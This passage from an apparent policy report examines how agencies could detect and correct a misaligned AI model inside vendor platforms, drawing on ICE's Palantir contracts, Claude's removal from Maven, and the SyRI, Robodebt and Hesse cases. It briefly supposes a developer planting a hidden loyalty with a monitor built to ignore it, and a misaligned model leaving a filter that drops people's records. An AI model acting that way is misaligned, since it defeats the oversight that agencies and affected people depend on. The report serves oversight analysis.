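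To help detect misalignment, a developer could supply monitors that the agency runs itself. The agency would keep the transcripts and decide whether to act on an alert. Its staff would need the skill to interpret the alerts, and a developer that had planted a hidden loyalty could supply a monitor that ignored it. An independent evaluator with access to both the model and the records would be a better check on such a developer. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a rough example of this arrangement. It covers an initial eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. An inspector inside a surveillance platform would need similar access plus permission to see law enforcement records.

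The government can likewise keep the power to stop a model. A developer that reports a fault needs someone at the agency who is required to respond, but it doesn't need to be able to shut the model down itself. But an agency may ignore a warning when its operations depend on the model.

### Models inside ICE's platform

The court filings describe classified military networks, and ICE's platform may work quite differently. DHS's inventory entries for ELITE and the tip line give no indication of where the models run, which affects what the developer could see:

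| Where the model runs | What the developer could see | Who could change the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Requests and answers, if the contract allows | The developer, perhaps before the agency notices |
| A cloud provider's or platform vendor's servers | Whatever the host passes on | The host, using versions the developer supplies |
| An isolated government network | Nothing, going by Anthropic's account of the Pentagon's | Government staff, using versions the developer supplies |

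The middle arrangement would suit a model that reaches ICE through Palantir, though this is a guess. It would put Palantir between the officer who meets the wrong family and the company that can retrain the model. ICE would have to report the problem to Palantir, which would have to pass it on to the developer. Palantir would also need enough detail to show that the fault was in the model rather than in a data feed or Palantir's own code.

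Anthropic argues in its statement on the supply chain dispute that the designation can legally apply only to Pentagon contract work, so a contractor could keep using Claude for other customers. A company's exclusion from military systems therefore doesn't show whether its models are used in immigration enforcement, or on what terms. The contracts that Just Futures Law is suing to obtain might show this. Their most useful terms would be those specifying who keeps the requests sent to the model and its answers, for how long, and who may read them.

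## Replacing a platform or its vendor

Suppose ICE learned that the model reading its warrants favoured certain addresses, and the developer could not fix it. ICE could swap the model for another and leave the rest of the software alone. It could move its records and staff to a different platform. Or it could end the function, which for address extraction would mean having clerks type in the addresses. These operations differ in how much the agency has to rebuild and in which faults remain afterwards:

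| | Swap the model | Move to another platform | End the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data connections | Stay in place | Engineers rebuild them | Staff close them |
| Record matching | Stays in place | New software matches the records again, or imports the old matches | Stops, but old matches remain in the files |
| Permissions | Stay in place | Administrators recreate them | Administrators withdraw them |
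| Security approval | The new model may need a review | The whole system needs approval | Not needed |
| Staff skills | Staff learn the new model's mistakes | Staff learn a new system | Staff relearn the manual work |
| Past annotations | Stay in place | Someone translates them or leaves them behind | Go into an archive |
| Faults that can survive | Wrong entries already written, bad feeds, bad matches | Wrong entries, bad feeds, and the model itself if the new vendor also uses it | Wrong entries, exported lists, past decisions |

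Moving to another platform doesn't necessarily remove a misaligned model. Competing vendors can license the same commercial models, so an agency that replaces Palantir could end up with the same model in the new vendor's product.

### Claude's removal from Maven

The best-documented model swap inside a Palantir platform took place at the Pentagon. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic, whose model Claude was then running in Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence analysis and targeting.

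Early accounts differed on how hard the removal would be. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models". But Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cited two people who said that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code. One of them expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software. Both accounts could be right, because adapting the prompts and workflows built around a model takes much longer than installing a new one.

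The Pentagon allowed six months to replace Anthropic's models. On September 10 its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Palantir work had moved "months ago". He also admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Early in October, BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

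Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then said on television that the replacement had had no operational impact. He added that people building applications on the platform now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He and Michael both had reasons to describe the change as painless, but the government did remove a deeply embedded model in a little over seven months and keep the platform.

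An agency would probably find it harder to replace a misaligned model than the Pentagon found it to replace Claude. The Pentagon was acting on a presidential order, so nobody had to prove anything about Claude's outputs. An official who suspected a subtle bias would have to justify months of disruption to replace a model that seemed to work well.

The official would also need to know that the new model was less systematically biased than the old one. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but a model can be popular or fast and still be biased. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about slightly more automation bias early in the transition. People would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

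A model's work can also stay in use after the model is replaced. If Claude wrote any of the workflows that Reuters described, its successors may still run inside them. A misaligned model could leave behind a filter that drops certain people's records, and replacing the model would not remove the filter. Code is easier to inspect than a model's weights, but someone has to think to inspect it.

### Why ICE bought ImmigrationOS from Palantir alone

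ICE has kept its case system with Palantir and has explained several times in writing why it preferred to stay. American agencies normally have to invite competing bids, and they must justify in writing any sole-source award, which gives work to one supplier without competition.

For ImmigrationOS, ICE cited "Urgency" as its legal authority. It awarded the work on April 11, 2025, by modifying a task order from 2022. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* reproduces the reasoning:

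- ICE needed the new targeting and tracking functions as soon as possible to carry out the president's executive orders.
- Palantir's software was already taking in data from ICE, the rest of DHS and outside sources, so nobody would have to build those connections again.
- The software already had an Authority to Operate, the formal security permission for a government system, which can take several months to obtain.
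- Palantir had learned how ICE works over more than a decade.

These are real advantages, but all except the first exist because ICE had already bought from Palantir. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues argue that dependence on a vendor cannot automatically justify buying more from it, since one purchase could then justify new ones indefinitely. They think the award may have violated the Competition in Contracting Act, but accept that ICE could defend it by citing urgency and the need for its systems to work together.

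ICE's *FALCON Operations* (2017) shows that ICE had reasoned this way before, when it wrote a limited-source justification for maintaining its older Palantir system. Two years later, ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019) supported a $49.9 million order for Palantir to maintain and improve ICM, its case management system, for 42 months. Palantir owned the source code of Gotham, the product underneath ICM, and did not let resellers use it, so no other company could repair the system. Four companies answered ICE's request for information, and ICE concluded that none could do the job. ICM had become fully operational only in August 2017, and ICE argued that replacing it so soon would waste the money spent on customising it.

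By 2019, though, ICE had bought the external interfaces and data warehousing separately from ICM to keep those parts open to competition, and it was considering doing the same with the help desk. An agency that buys this way can replace its case software and keep many of its data connections.

By June 2025 ICE wanted the next version of ICM to be a single platform for case management and analytics, with a central store for all of the law enforcement data held by HSI, its criminal investigations branch. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS to sole-source Investigative Case Management (ICM) system contract to Palantir* reproduces ICE's notice. ICE had received more than fifty responses to an earlier request, but it still expected to choose Palantir. It needed the system by September 2026. Palantir promised it in 10 months, while other companies estimated at least 18 to 24 months.

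ICE had caused some of this time pressure itself. It held an industry day in June 2023 and requested information in July 2024. A competitor that started work in July 2024 and kept to those estimates would have finished between January and July 2026, while one that started in June 2025 would have missed the deadline by at least three months. Using July 2024 as the start date is a little unfair to ICE, because choosing a supplier takes time.

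The notice also made the vendor fully responsible for moving the old data, which is presumably a much smaller job for the company that built the old system. Palantir's advantage in security approval was less clear, because ICM was certified at the "Moderate" level of FedRAMP, the federal cloud security programme, and its replacement had to meet the "High" level, so Palantir needed to upgrade too.

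Open-source tools in ICE's planned data store could make it easier to leave Palantir. Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone* reports that the store will use Apache Iceberg and Trino, which other companies' software can work with. A table of addresses should therefore be fairly easy to move. Analysts' notes, access rules and links between people would be harder to move if they exist only in Palantir's own format.

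### How the contracts grew

Federal spending data show that by early April 2026 ICE had committed $150.7 million under the 2022 task order, about three times the value of the 2019 order. The total covers maintenance and custom enhancements to ICM, and ICE modified the same order to buy ImmigrationOS. At the end of April, ICE committed another $86.3 million under a new order, running until May 2027, to modernise the deportation branch's case management. In June, it paid Palantir about $45.8 million to modernise the investigative system (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*).

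DHS has also made it easier for its other agencies to buy from the company. GovDash's *Limited Sources Justification DHS Wide Palantir Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2026) lists a May notice explaining why DHS limited competition for a department-wide agreement. The blog divergentcompute dates the agreement to February 19 and puts its ceiling at $1 billion, though agencies may spend far less.

The same caution applies to the Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, which combined many existing contracts and is worth up to $10 billion over a decade. The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* cites data showing that the federal government has committed $3.2 billion to the company since 2024, roughly half of it through contracts on which nobody else bid. The memo, a draft from August 2026, gives no legal ground for skipping a competition. The Pentagon called such memos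 standard practice.

Dependence can also start with a small contract. Mathews (2025) reported in *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* that the citizenship agency, USCIS, hired Palantir for the first time in October 2025, paying less than $100,000 for "Phase 0" of a platform for vetting "wedding-based schemes". USCIS could abandon a project that small without much trouble. If it builds data connections and obtains security approval, it will have the same reasons as ICE to buy the next phase from Palantir.

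This could weaken detection as well as correction. ELITE gets some of its addresses from USCIS, and at present an investigator might use a USCIS file to check a match made by ICE's software. If both agencies eventually match records with the same vendor's tools, that file will no longer be an independent record.

### Visa records moving to Foundry

In October 2026 ICE decided to move another system, the Visa Security Program Tracking System, onto Palantir's software. The system holds case records used to screen visa applicants, and ICE had planned to have companies compete for a contract to maintain it. HigherGov lists a forecast for a $5 million to $10 million contract reserved for small businesses, with an award expected on September 26. According to Sweetspot's *RFI* (2026), the work included maintenance, database management, training, security and connections to other agencies' systems.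 SamSearch's *RFI* (2026) shows that ICE posted its request for information on May 8 and gave companies until May 15 to reply.

Kimery (2026), in *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry*, reported on October 9 that ICE had cancelled the competition for its visa vetting system. According to Tang, ICE's five-page justification, published two days earlier, included no price, schedule or evaluation of why it had chosen Palantir. The existing contractor, Steampunk, received $1.65 million to keep the old system running for up to two years while ICE looks for a DHS contractor able to move it to Foundry. The visa software previously sent data to an analytical system built by Palantir, and will now run on Palantir's platform.

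The DHS inspector general found problems with the records in 2022. Of the 120 visa files examined, 13 (about 11 percent) lacked enough support for the analysts' conclusions, and failed data transfers had left case notes incomplete. All three of the audit's recommendations were still open on October 9, 2026. Tang found nothing in the justification about verifying the records after they arrive.

The audit's findings show how a fault can persist after the system that produced it is replaced, although the audit did not concern a misaligned model. An analyst who opens a note that stops mid-sentence may realise that something is missing, but a language model on the new platform might summarise the same note in a paragraph that looks complete. An auditor who later found the summary's conclusion unsupported might blame the new model for an old transfer error, or mistake a real fault in the model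 for one.

While Steampunk keeps the old system running, ICE can compare a sample of files before and after the move and restore missing notes from their original sources. This will be much harder once the old system closes.

### RAVEn and the New York police

HSI also tried to build its own analytics platform, RAVEn. Tang cites an August 2026 inspector general's report, which found that HSI had spent more than $150 million on it. That is about as much as ICE had committed to Palantir under the 2022 order by April 2026. Agents in six of the eleven field offices inspectors examined had largely stopped using RAVEn, and the agency began to decommission it. Tang argues that after such a failure, moving to a platform that already works is the sound engineering choice. That seems reasonable for ICE, although one failed project doesn't show that every agency's own platform would fail.

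New York's police department had more success replacing its software but also more trouble with its records. It had used Palantir since at least 2012 and was paying $3.5 million a year as of 2015. In the summer of 2016 it started work on a replacement called Cobalt, which combined IBM products with software the department wrote itself. In February 2017 it announced internally that it would switch by the beginning of July.

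BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir* reports that the dispute was about the analysis police had produced with the software, such as connections between people and crimes. In February, the department asked for a copy of the analysis and a key for translating it into Cobalt's format. Palantir delivered a file in May but withheld the key, arguing that it would expose intellectual property. In June, Palantir supplied a readable file, but the department said it contained only the data police had originally put in. Palantir maintained that customers could access their data and analysis at any time in an open format.

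The department could still view the old analysis because its software licence had no end date. But detectives might have to switch between two systems to follow one case, and the old system would get no upgrades and no support if it failed.

The city council could hardly have prevented this by insisting on better export terms, because its members didn't know what the police were buying. Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD’s Lack of Transparency* reported that the council had not known about the dispute. Public purchase orders showed at least $2.5 million in payments over five years, but at the rate in Palantir's internal email the total would have been $17.5 million.

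Losing analysis that a faulty model helped to produce would keep any false connections out of the new system. But investigators would also lose the record of those connections, which they would need to find the people affected and reopen their cases. An agency in this position should keep the old analysis readable for auditors without importing it into live files.

### Contracts that ended

A defender of common platforms can point out that some customers do leave. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that New York City's public hospitals were letting their Palantir contract end, after protests. The hospitals had paid almost $4 million since 2023, mainly for help billing Medicaid and other public benefits. The Next Web reports that France's foreign intelligence service is replacing Palantir with a French alternative, and that France and Germany are backing a European competitor. By contrast,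 the British government holds Palantir contracts worth about £670 million.

The French decision is more relevant because intelligence work resembles domestic surveillance much more than hospital billing does. But the plan is still in progress, so it is not yet clear how much of its past analysis the French service will be able to transfer.

Outside pressure can also lead an agency to open a contract to competition. ICE planned to give a data analytics contract to Thomson Reuters Special Services without competition, then withdrew the plan in August 2026 after industry feedback. Smith (2026), in *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA*, reported that the company still won the contract, for $125 million over five years. It may have been the best bidder, but an existing supplier still has advantages when an agency allows others to bid.

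### Ending a function

Officials can end a function easily when other work doesn't depend on it. ICE retired its Hurricane Score and Amsterdam dropped its welfare-fraud model, and staff in both places could still decide cases without a score. ICM, by contrast, is the official record of every HSI investigation, so ICE cannot just switch it off while prosecutors and agents need the files.

ELITE falls somewhere in between. ICE arrested people for years without it and could do so again. But when buying ImmigrationOS, ICE told procurement officials that lacking such capabilities "severely limits" its ability to carry out the president's orders. An agency that justified buying a tool this way will find it awkward to switch it off over a suspected bias.

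A narrower shutdown, in which ICE switched off only the faulty extractor and kept the map, would be easier to defend. If the extractor added 200 wrong addresses a month, it would add 1,400 over the seven months that the Pentagon needed to replace Claude, or 4,800 during a 24-month move to another platform. Once switched off, it would add none. Clerks would have to type in the addresses instead. At five minutes each, 10,000 warrants a month would take about 830 hours, or the work of five or six people. ICE could keep this up until it found a better model.

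A summariser or a ranking tool would be harder to suspend in this way. Reading every tip in full takes much longer than copying an address, and the staff who used to do it may have moved to other work.

### Which operation is hard

Moving to another platform is harder than replacing a model. The Pentagon replaced a model in months, but ICE's prospective suppliers would have needed at least a year and a half to replace its case system, and HSI's own alternative failed after costing $150 million. New York's police switched platforms in about a year, but they had begun building the replacement before they cancelled the contract, and they still could not get their analysis out of the old platform in the form they wanted.

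The defence of common platforms is therefore right about models but weaker for platforms. A model is easy to replace because the data connections, permissions and record matching belong to the platform, and an agency that leaves the platform has to rebuild them. Each function added to the platform increases that work and removes a possible alternative. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the military's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems.

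Misalignment is a fault in the model, which is easier to change than the rest of the platform. That is fairly reassuring, but an agency often depends on the platform vendor to help find the fault, supply the logs and install a substitute. If the vendor is slow or unwilling, the agency's main leverage is the threat to leave, which is weaker if the vendor knows that leaving would take a long time.

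An agency could make that threat more credible by exporting a few hundred cases each year, with their links, notes and permissions, into another company's software and asking officers to work on them there. New York's police discovered what was missing from their export only after they had set a date to leave.

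## Correction by courts, auditors and legislatures

Outside bodies may still force an agency to change course when it cannot or does not want to leave its vendor. Courts and public inquiries have stopped or restricted several government data systems, though this usually took years.

### What an outside body needs

To order a correction, a person or body must know that the system exists and have authority over it, evidence of what is wrong, and a remedy that the agency must obey. The family at 14 Alder Street would struggle to meet any of these requirements. They know that officers came to the wrong house, but nobody has told them that a model took the address from a warrant.

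American courts can lack the authority to correct an error because they hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose files the agency had sent to other businesses could seek damages for the false marks. By that reasoning, a person with a false pin on ICE's map might have no case until somebody acts on it.

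Evidence would be even harder to get, because the family's lawyers would need the model's outputs for many other people to show that it was biased. If the family won, an order to leave that one family alone would not change the model.

An inspector general can demand records without waiting for a lawsuit but can usually only recommend changes. A legislature can rewrite the rules, but its members need to know what to ask about. Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that German ministers' accountability to parliament could become meaningless because too little is known about the software that security agencies use. The American court that restricted the NSA's searches in 2009 had ample authority, but for more than two years it lacked an accurate description of the system.

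### SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for "system risk indication", to look for welfare, tax and labour fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. Two or more agencies asked the social affairs minister to run a project, usually in one neighbourhood. A separate body joined their records, replaced names with codes and compared the result with a risk model. Each warning sign added points, rarer signs added more, and a total above a fixed threshold produced a "potential hit". Analysts then saw the decoded records and decided whether to issue a risk report, which the government could keep for up to two years.

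The SyRI law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, including debts, housing, education and health insurance. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, warned that it was difficult to think of any personal data the list left out. The government went ahead, and from 2015 it launched five projects, all in what it called problem districts. People learned that SyRI had flagged them only if they asked or an investigation followed.

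Several civil rights organisations, two writers and a council representing benefit claimants sued over SyRI in March 2018. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty submitted a brief criticising the system. The court ruled the writers' and the council's claims inadmissible. But Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of the public, so the case could continue without anyone proving that SyRI had wronged a particular person.

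The government said SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court found that it could not assess this, because the government had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, arguing that citizens might adjust their behaviour. The judges assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it. They also gave little weight to the analysts' check for false positives, because how analysts made the final selection was also secret.

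On February 5, 2020, a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court did not find that the model had flagged the wrong people. This is encouraging for anyone worried about misalignment, because a court can stop a system that nobody can check even if no one has proved what is wrong with it.

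The drawback is that any fault remained unknown. The claimants had asked for the risk models used in two projects, but the court refused and referred them to a separate procedure in the administrative courts. An agency that built a successor could therefore repeat a bias that nobody had identified.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was simpler and did far more measurable harm. The Squiz's *The Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) traces it to 2015, when the government set up an automated system to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year.

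With invented but typical figures, suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The tax office records A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, this becomes A$1,000 each, so the person seems to have been working while on the benefit. If the rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the apparent overpayment is

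13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

The true overpayment is zero. The person then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. The later inquiry found that the scheme was known from its inception to be inconsistent with social security law, according to Schneider's summary in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government also sent people letters about their debts, so they had the notice that SyRI's subjects lacked, but Robodebt still lasted for years.

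One reason is that each remedy applied to only one person. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal held that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted those decisions without appealing, but kept using the method on everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero, which ended her case before a judge could rule on the method. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the court declared her debt invalid in November 2019 with the government's consent. That month the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

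The same tactic could protect a faulty model. ICE could release each person whose lawyer questions an address, so that no court rules on the extractor and it stays in use.

The full story emerged from a royal commission, an inquiry with unusual powers. The government set it up on August 18, 2022, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into Robodebt*. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) lists 200 notices to give information, 180 notices to produce documents and 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, far more than almost any private litigant could obtain.

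The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) delivered its report on July 7, 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Part of the commission's report covers the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, whose checks did not or could not stop the scheme.

Robodebt's software did the calculation that officials had chosen, so it was not misaligned. The case shows how long a known fault can last when officials want to keep the system.

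### The German ruling on police data analysis

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, the Palantir product that also underlies ICE's case system, and called it hessenDATA. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes how the platform automatically copied records from three police databases. One was a case management system that included witnesses, complainants and people involved in traffic accidents. Some 2,099 people had access to the platform, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The state argued that valuable clues had gone unnoticed because data was scattered across databases, notably during a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU.

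Hesse passed a law to authorise the platform in 2018. GFF, a German civil rights group, and its partners challenged the law in 2019, according to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. GFF filed a complaint against a similar law in Hamburg in November 2020. On February 16, 2023, the court held that both laws let police analyse data with too little justification. It ruled that, because the laws did not limit the data or methods, police could use these powers only where specific facts pointed to a danger to something as important as life or liberty.

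The court's remarks on artificial intelligence bear more directly on misalignment. It said that a self-learning system can move away from its original programming until its results are hard to scrutinise, and that "State oversight over the technology could then be rendered impossible." It allowed police to use such systems only with special procedural safeguards. The judges added that software from private companies or foreign states carries a risk of undetected manipulation, which would include a planted loyalty. They noted that conventional software can also be too complex for its users to follow, so they did not treat it as safe either.

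The court said that a legislature may have to provide for state monitoring of the software's performance over time when the data matching is complex. A single test before purchase would not meet that requirement. The court also linked traceability to correction, reasoning that legal protection for individuals and administrative oversight both depend on someone being able to identify and correct errors.

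In these passages the court set out principles but did not decide whether Hesse's safeguards were good enough. It declared that part of the complaint inadmissible because the complainants had not argued it in enough detail. It also did not find that Hesse was using self-learning software.

German law requires police to label data according to how they obtained it, but everyone at the hearing who addressed the point said police were not doing this. The case management system could not store such labels. Police therefore had no reliable way to filter out material from wiretaps or undercover work, and an investigator would have had trouble tracing a false connection to its source.

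In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that judges must assess what a law permits, even if the capability arrives only with future technology. This standard is perhaps the most useful part of the ruling for later models. Both states had argued that their police did not use the full range of methods the law allowed, and that current technology could not do so anyway. DHS, by contrast, exempted ELITE on the basis of what the model does now. Under the German approach, a legislature that wants light safeguards has to write limits on the software into the law, so permission meant for a simple tool does not automatically extend to a more capable successor.

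The Hamburg provision became void before police had used it. Hesse could keep using its platform until September 30, 2023, under stricter conditions. Police had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and would commit similar ones. They also had to record their reasons each time and leave out data from intrusive surveillance. About 12,000 of the 14,000 yearly uses came under the power that the court restricted. If police had used that power at the same rate since mid-2018, they would have used it roughly 55,000 times before the ruling.

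### German laws since 2023

The ruling set out how legislatures could authorise data analysis, and many of them did so. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of new state and federal laws. It notes that the court had also demanded improvements, without banning the technique, in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on security agencies' use of information.

Litigation has been slow. GFF filed a second complaint against Hesse in June 2024, arguing that the amended law leaves essential rules to the police. In July 2025 it challenged Bavaria, whose police had used their version of Gotham for at least a year without a legal basis. Both cases are pending. In February 2026 the court declined to hear a complaint filed against North Rhine-Westphalia in October 2022, after the state had amended its law extensively in late 2025. The state's police still use Gotham.

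That outcome may be a success if the amendments fixed the problems. But a state can also change its law each time a challenge nears a decision, much as the Australian government cancelled Masterton's debt. The complainants then have to start again.

Germany's federal police may be next to gain powers of automated data analysis. The interior ministry published draft laws in April 2026, and on October 20 the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the drafts leave open how to protect people from discrimination, keep humans in control and let those affected challenge a result effectively. The EU's AI Act may supply some of these safeguards. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, argues that police analysis tools will regularly count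 as high-risk under the act, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight once that part of the act applies.

### How long correction took

| | SyRI | Robodebt | Hesse's police platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Legal basis in January 2014, with forerunners from before 2010 | 2015 | Purchase in 2017, legal basis in 2018 |
| Early warning | Council of State, 2014 | Government lawyers, late 2014 | Constitutional complaint, 2019 |
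| Finding | February 2020 | Court order in November 2019, royal commission report in July 2023 | February 2023 |
| Halt | February 2020 | November 2019 | None; stricter conditions from February 2023 |
| Repair | No court-ordered disclosure or deletion | Refunds from 2020, class action settlement in 2021 | New state law in 2023, under challenge |
| Decisive evidence | The law's wording, and the government's failure to show how the model worked | Debt records in court, then internal documents that the commission obtained | The law's wording, and statements by the police ministry and data protection officials |

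In Hesse the court also heard Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, so it had independent technical advice. But no court ruling in the table depended on an outsider running the software and finding a fault. The judges relied on statutes, official statements and individual records. A misaligned model's preferences would not appear in any of these, so courts are better placed to demand that a system be checkable than to find its faults.

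The delays would be awkward for any agency that changes models often. The SyRI lawsuit alone took just over 22 months. If the agency replaced its model every four months, the judgment would concern a model five versions older than the one in use, unless the court ruled on the law or the procedures, as the Dutch and German judges did.

The cases do not establish that automation or centralisation caused the delays. Robodebt used arithmetic, the Dutch government described SyRI as a decision tree, and the German court did not establish that Hesse used AI at all. Robodebt lasted because officials disregarded legal advice and confined adverse rulings to single cases, which they could also have done with a paper-based system. Constitutional courts are slow to decide all kinds of complaints, including those that don't involve automation.

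There is also no baseline for these cases, such as how long the same agencies took to correct unlawful practices that clerks carried out by hand. The sample is also skewed because the cases are famous. Courts rarely see faults that staff fix quickly, such as the bias that Amsterdam found while testing its own welfare model, and they never see faults that nobody notices.

Automation increased the harm done by each month of delay. Before Robodebt, Australian officials reviewed about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. At the scheme's height, the system sent about 20,000 notices a week. Even if an error takes no longer to correct than it did with clerks, a system that processes cases about 50 times as fast will affect about 50 times as many people before the correction.

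### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Dutch, Australian and German systems faced courts that could rule against the government. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which flags people for Chinese police, has had no such check. Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from leaked documents and from a phone app that officials used to send it information and receive assignments.

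Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. Its 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, found that the app prompted officials to record details such as a person's blood type and the colour of their car, and directed them to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Later that year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin covering one week in June 2017. That week the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for the internment camps.

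The app's code showed what officials entered and what they were told to do, but not how the central system weighed that information, because the weighing happened on a server. Similarly, a leak from an agency that uses a language model might expose the instructions given to the model, as the leaked user guide exposed ELITE's filters, but not the preferences the model had learned.

Detection by outsiders also led to no correction inside China. Human Rights Watch had technical evidence but no court to take it to, and detainees had no independent judge. Officials in Xinjiang may well have corrected faults that interfered with their own aims, since they sent results back to the platform, but they had no comparable reason to correct the detention of harmless people. This is not evidence of misalignment, because the platform apparently did what the authorities wanted. Independent correction was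 absent in this case, whereas it was slow in the other three.

### What a halt leaves behind

Records joined for an analysis stay joined after the analysis is switched off. In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, Botta (2026) points out that German police combine data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders in a permanent pool before they run any search. The laws set no time limit for keeping this pool, which he considers unconstitutional in itself. If a court banned only the searches, the pool would remain available to later tools.

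In the SyRI judgment, the court struck down the provisions on SyRI but upheld the general power of agencies to exchange data about fraud. It also refused to order the destruction of all the personal data involved, calling the request too general for a collective lawsuit. However, existing rules required the body that joined the records to destroy its project files within four weeks of sending on the potential hits, and limited how long the minister could keep the rest.

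Hesse's platform synchronised regularly with the source databases, so a record that police deleted from those databases would also disappear from the platform, though not from exported lists or other agencies' files.

Past decisions are harder to undo, some more than others. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people through Robodebt. Each debt had a name, an amount and a known method of calculation, so the government could work out whom to repay. It could not undo the distress, or what people had done under pressure to find the money. ICE might not even be able to identify the people harmed by wrong enforcement leads, because it would have to know which arrests began with an address that the model had misread. If it could identify them, it still could not undo their detention.

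A later model may also learn from the earlier one's results. Under the SyRI rules, agencies reported the outcome of each risk report, and analysts could use those outcomes to adjust the risk model, which could carry a bias from one model into the next. DHS says the developers of ELITE's models trained them without ICE data, which removes this danger for now. It would return if ICE or Palantir adapted a model using the addresses that officers had accepted.

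In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures, as well as pictures it had kept improperly. The commission regulates companies, so it could not give ICE such an order, but a court could order the same remedy, or a statute could require it.

### American oversight offices

Three federal bodies might look into a suspected fault in ICE's models, and none of them can order the agency to switch one off.

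The DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints from the public and advises the department. The Alder Street family would naturally complain there, and if the office received many such complaints, it could notice that they came from one neighbourhood. In March 2025 DHS moved to dismiss almost all of the office's roughly 150 staff, along with those of two ombudsman offices, saying the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department said the office would continue its legally required work. An office that has lost most of its experienced investigators can still record individual complaints, but it is much less likely to notice a pattern in them.

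The DHS inspector general is in a stronger position. President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 but left this one in place. The office has access to the department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors, so it could demand Palantir's logs as well as ICE's. It has continued to report on DHS technology, including the missing entries in the AI inventory and the failure of RAVEn.

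The auditor has trouble getting the problems it finds fixed. All three recommendations from its 2022 audit of visa records were still open four years later. The law also allows the homeland security secretary to stop an audit that would require access to certain sensitive information, such as intelligence or details of ongoing criminal investigations, though the secretary's reasons must go to Congress. An audit of a model that reads live case files could plausibly fall under that power.

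The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has good access to secret programmes, but its remit is counterterrorism, so an ordinary deportation tool would mostly fall outside it. The board has five seats and needs three members to make formal decisions. The president removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member. The board was still publishing in April 2026.

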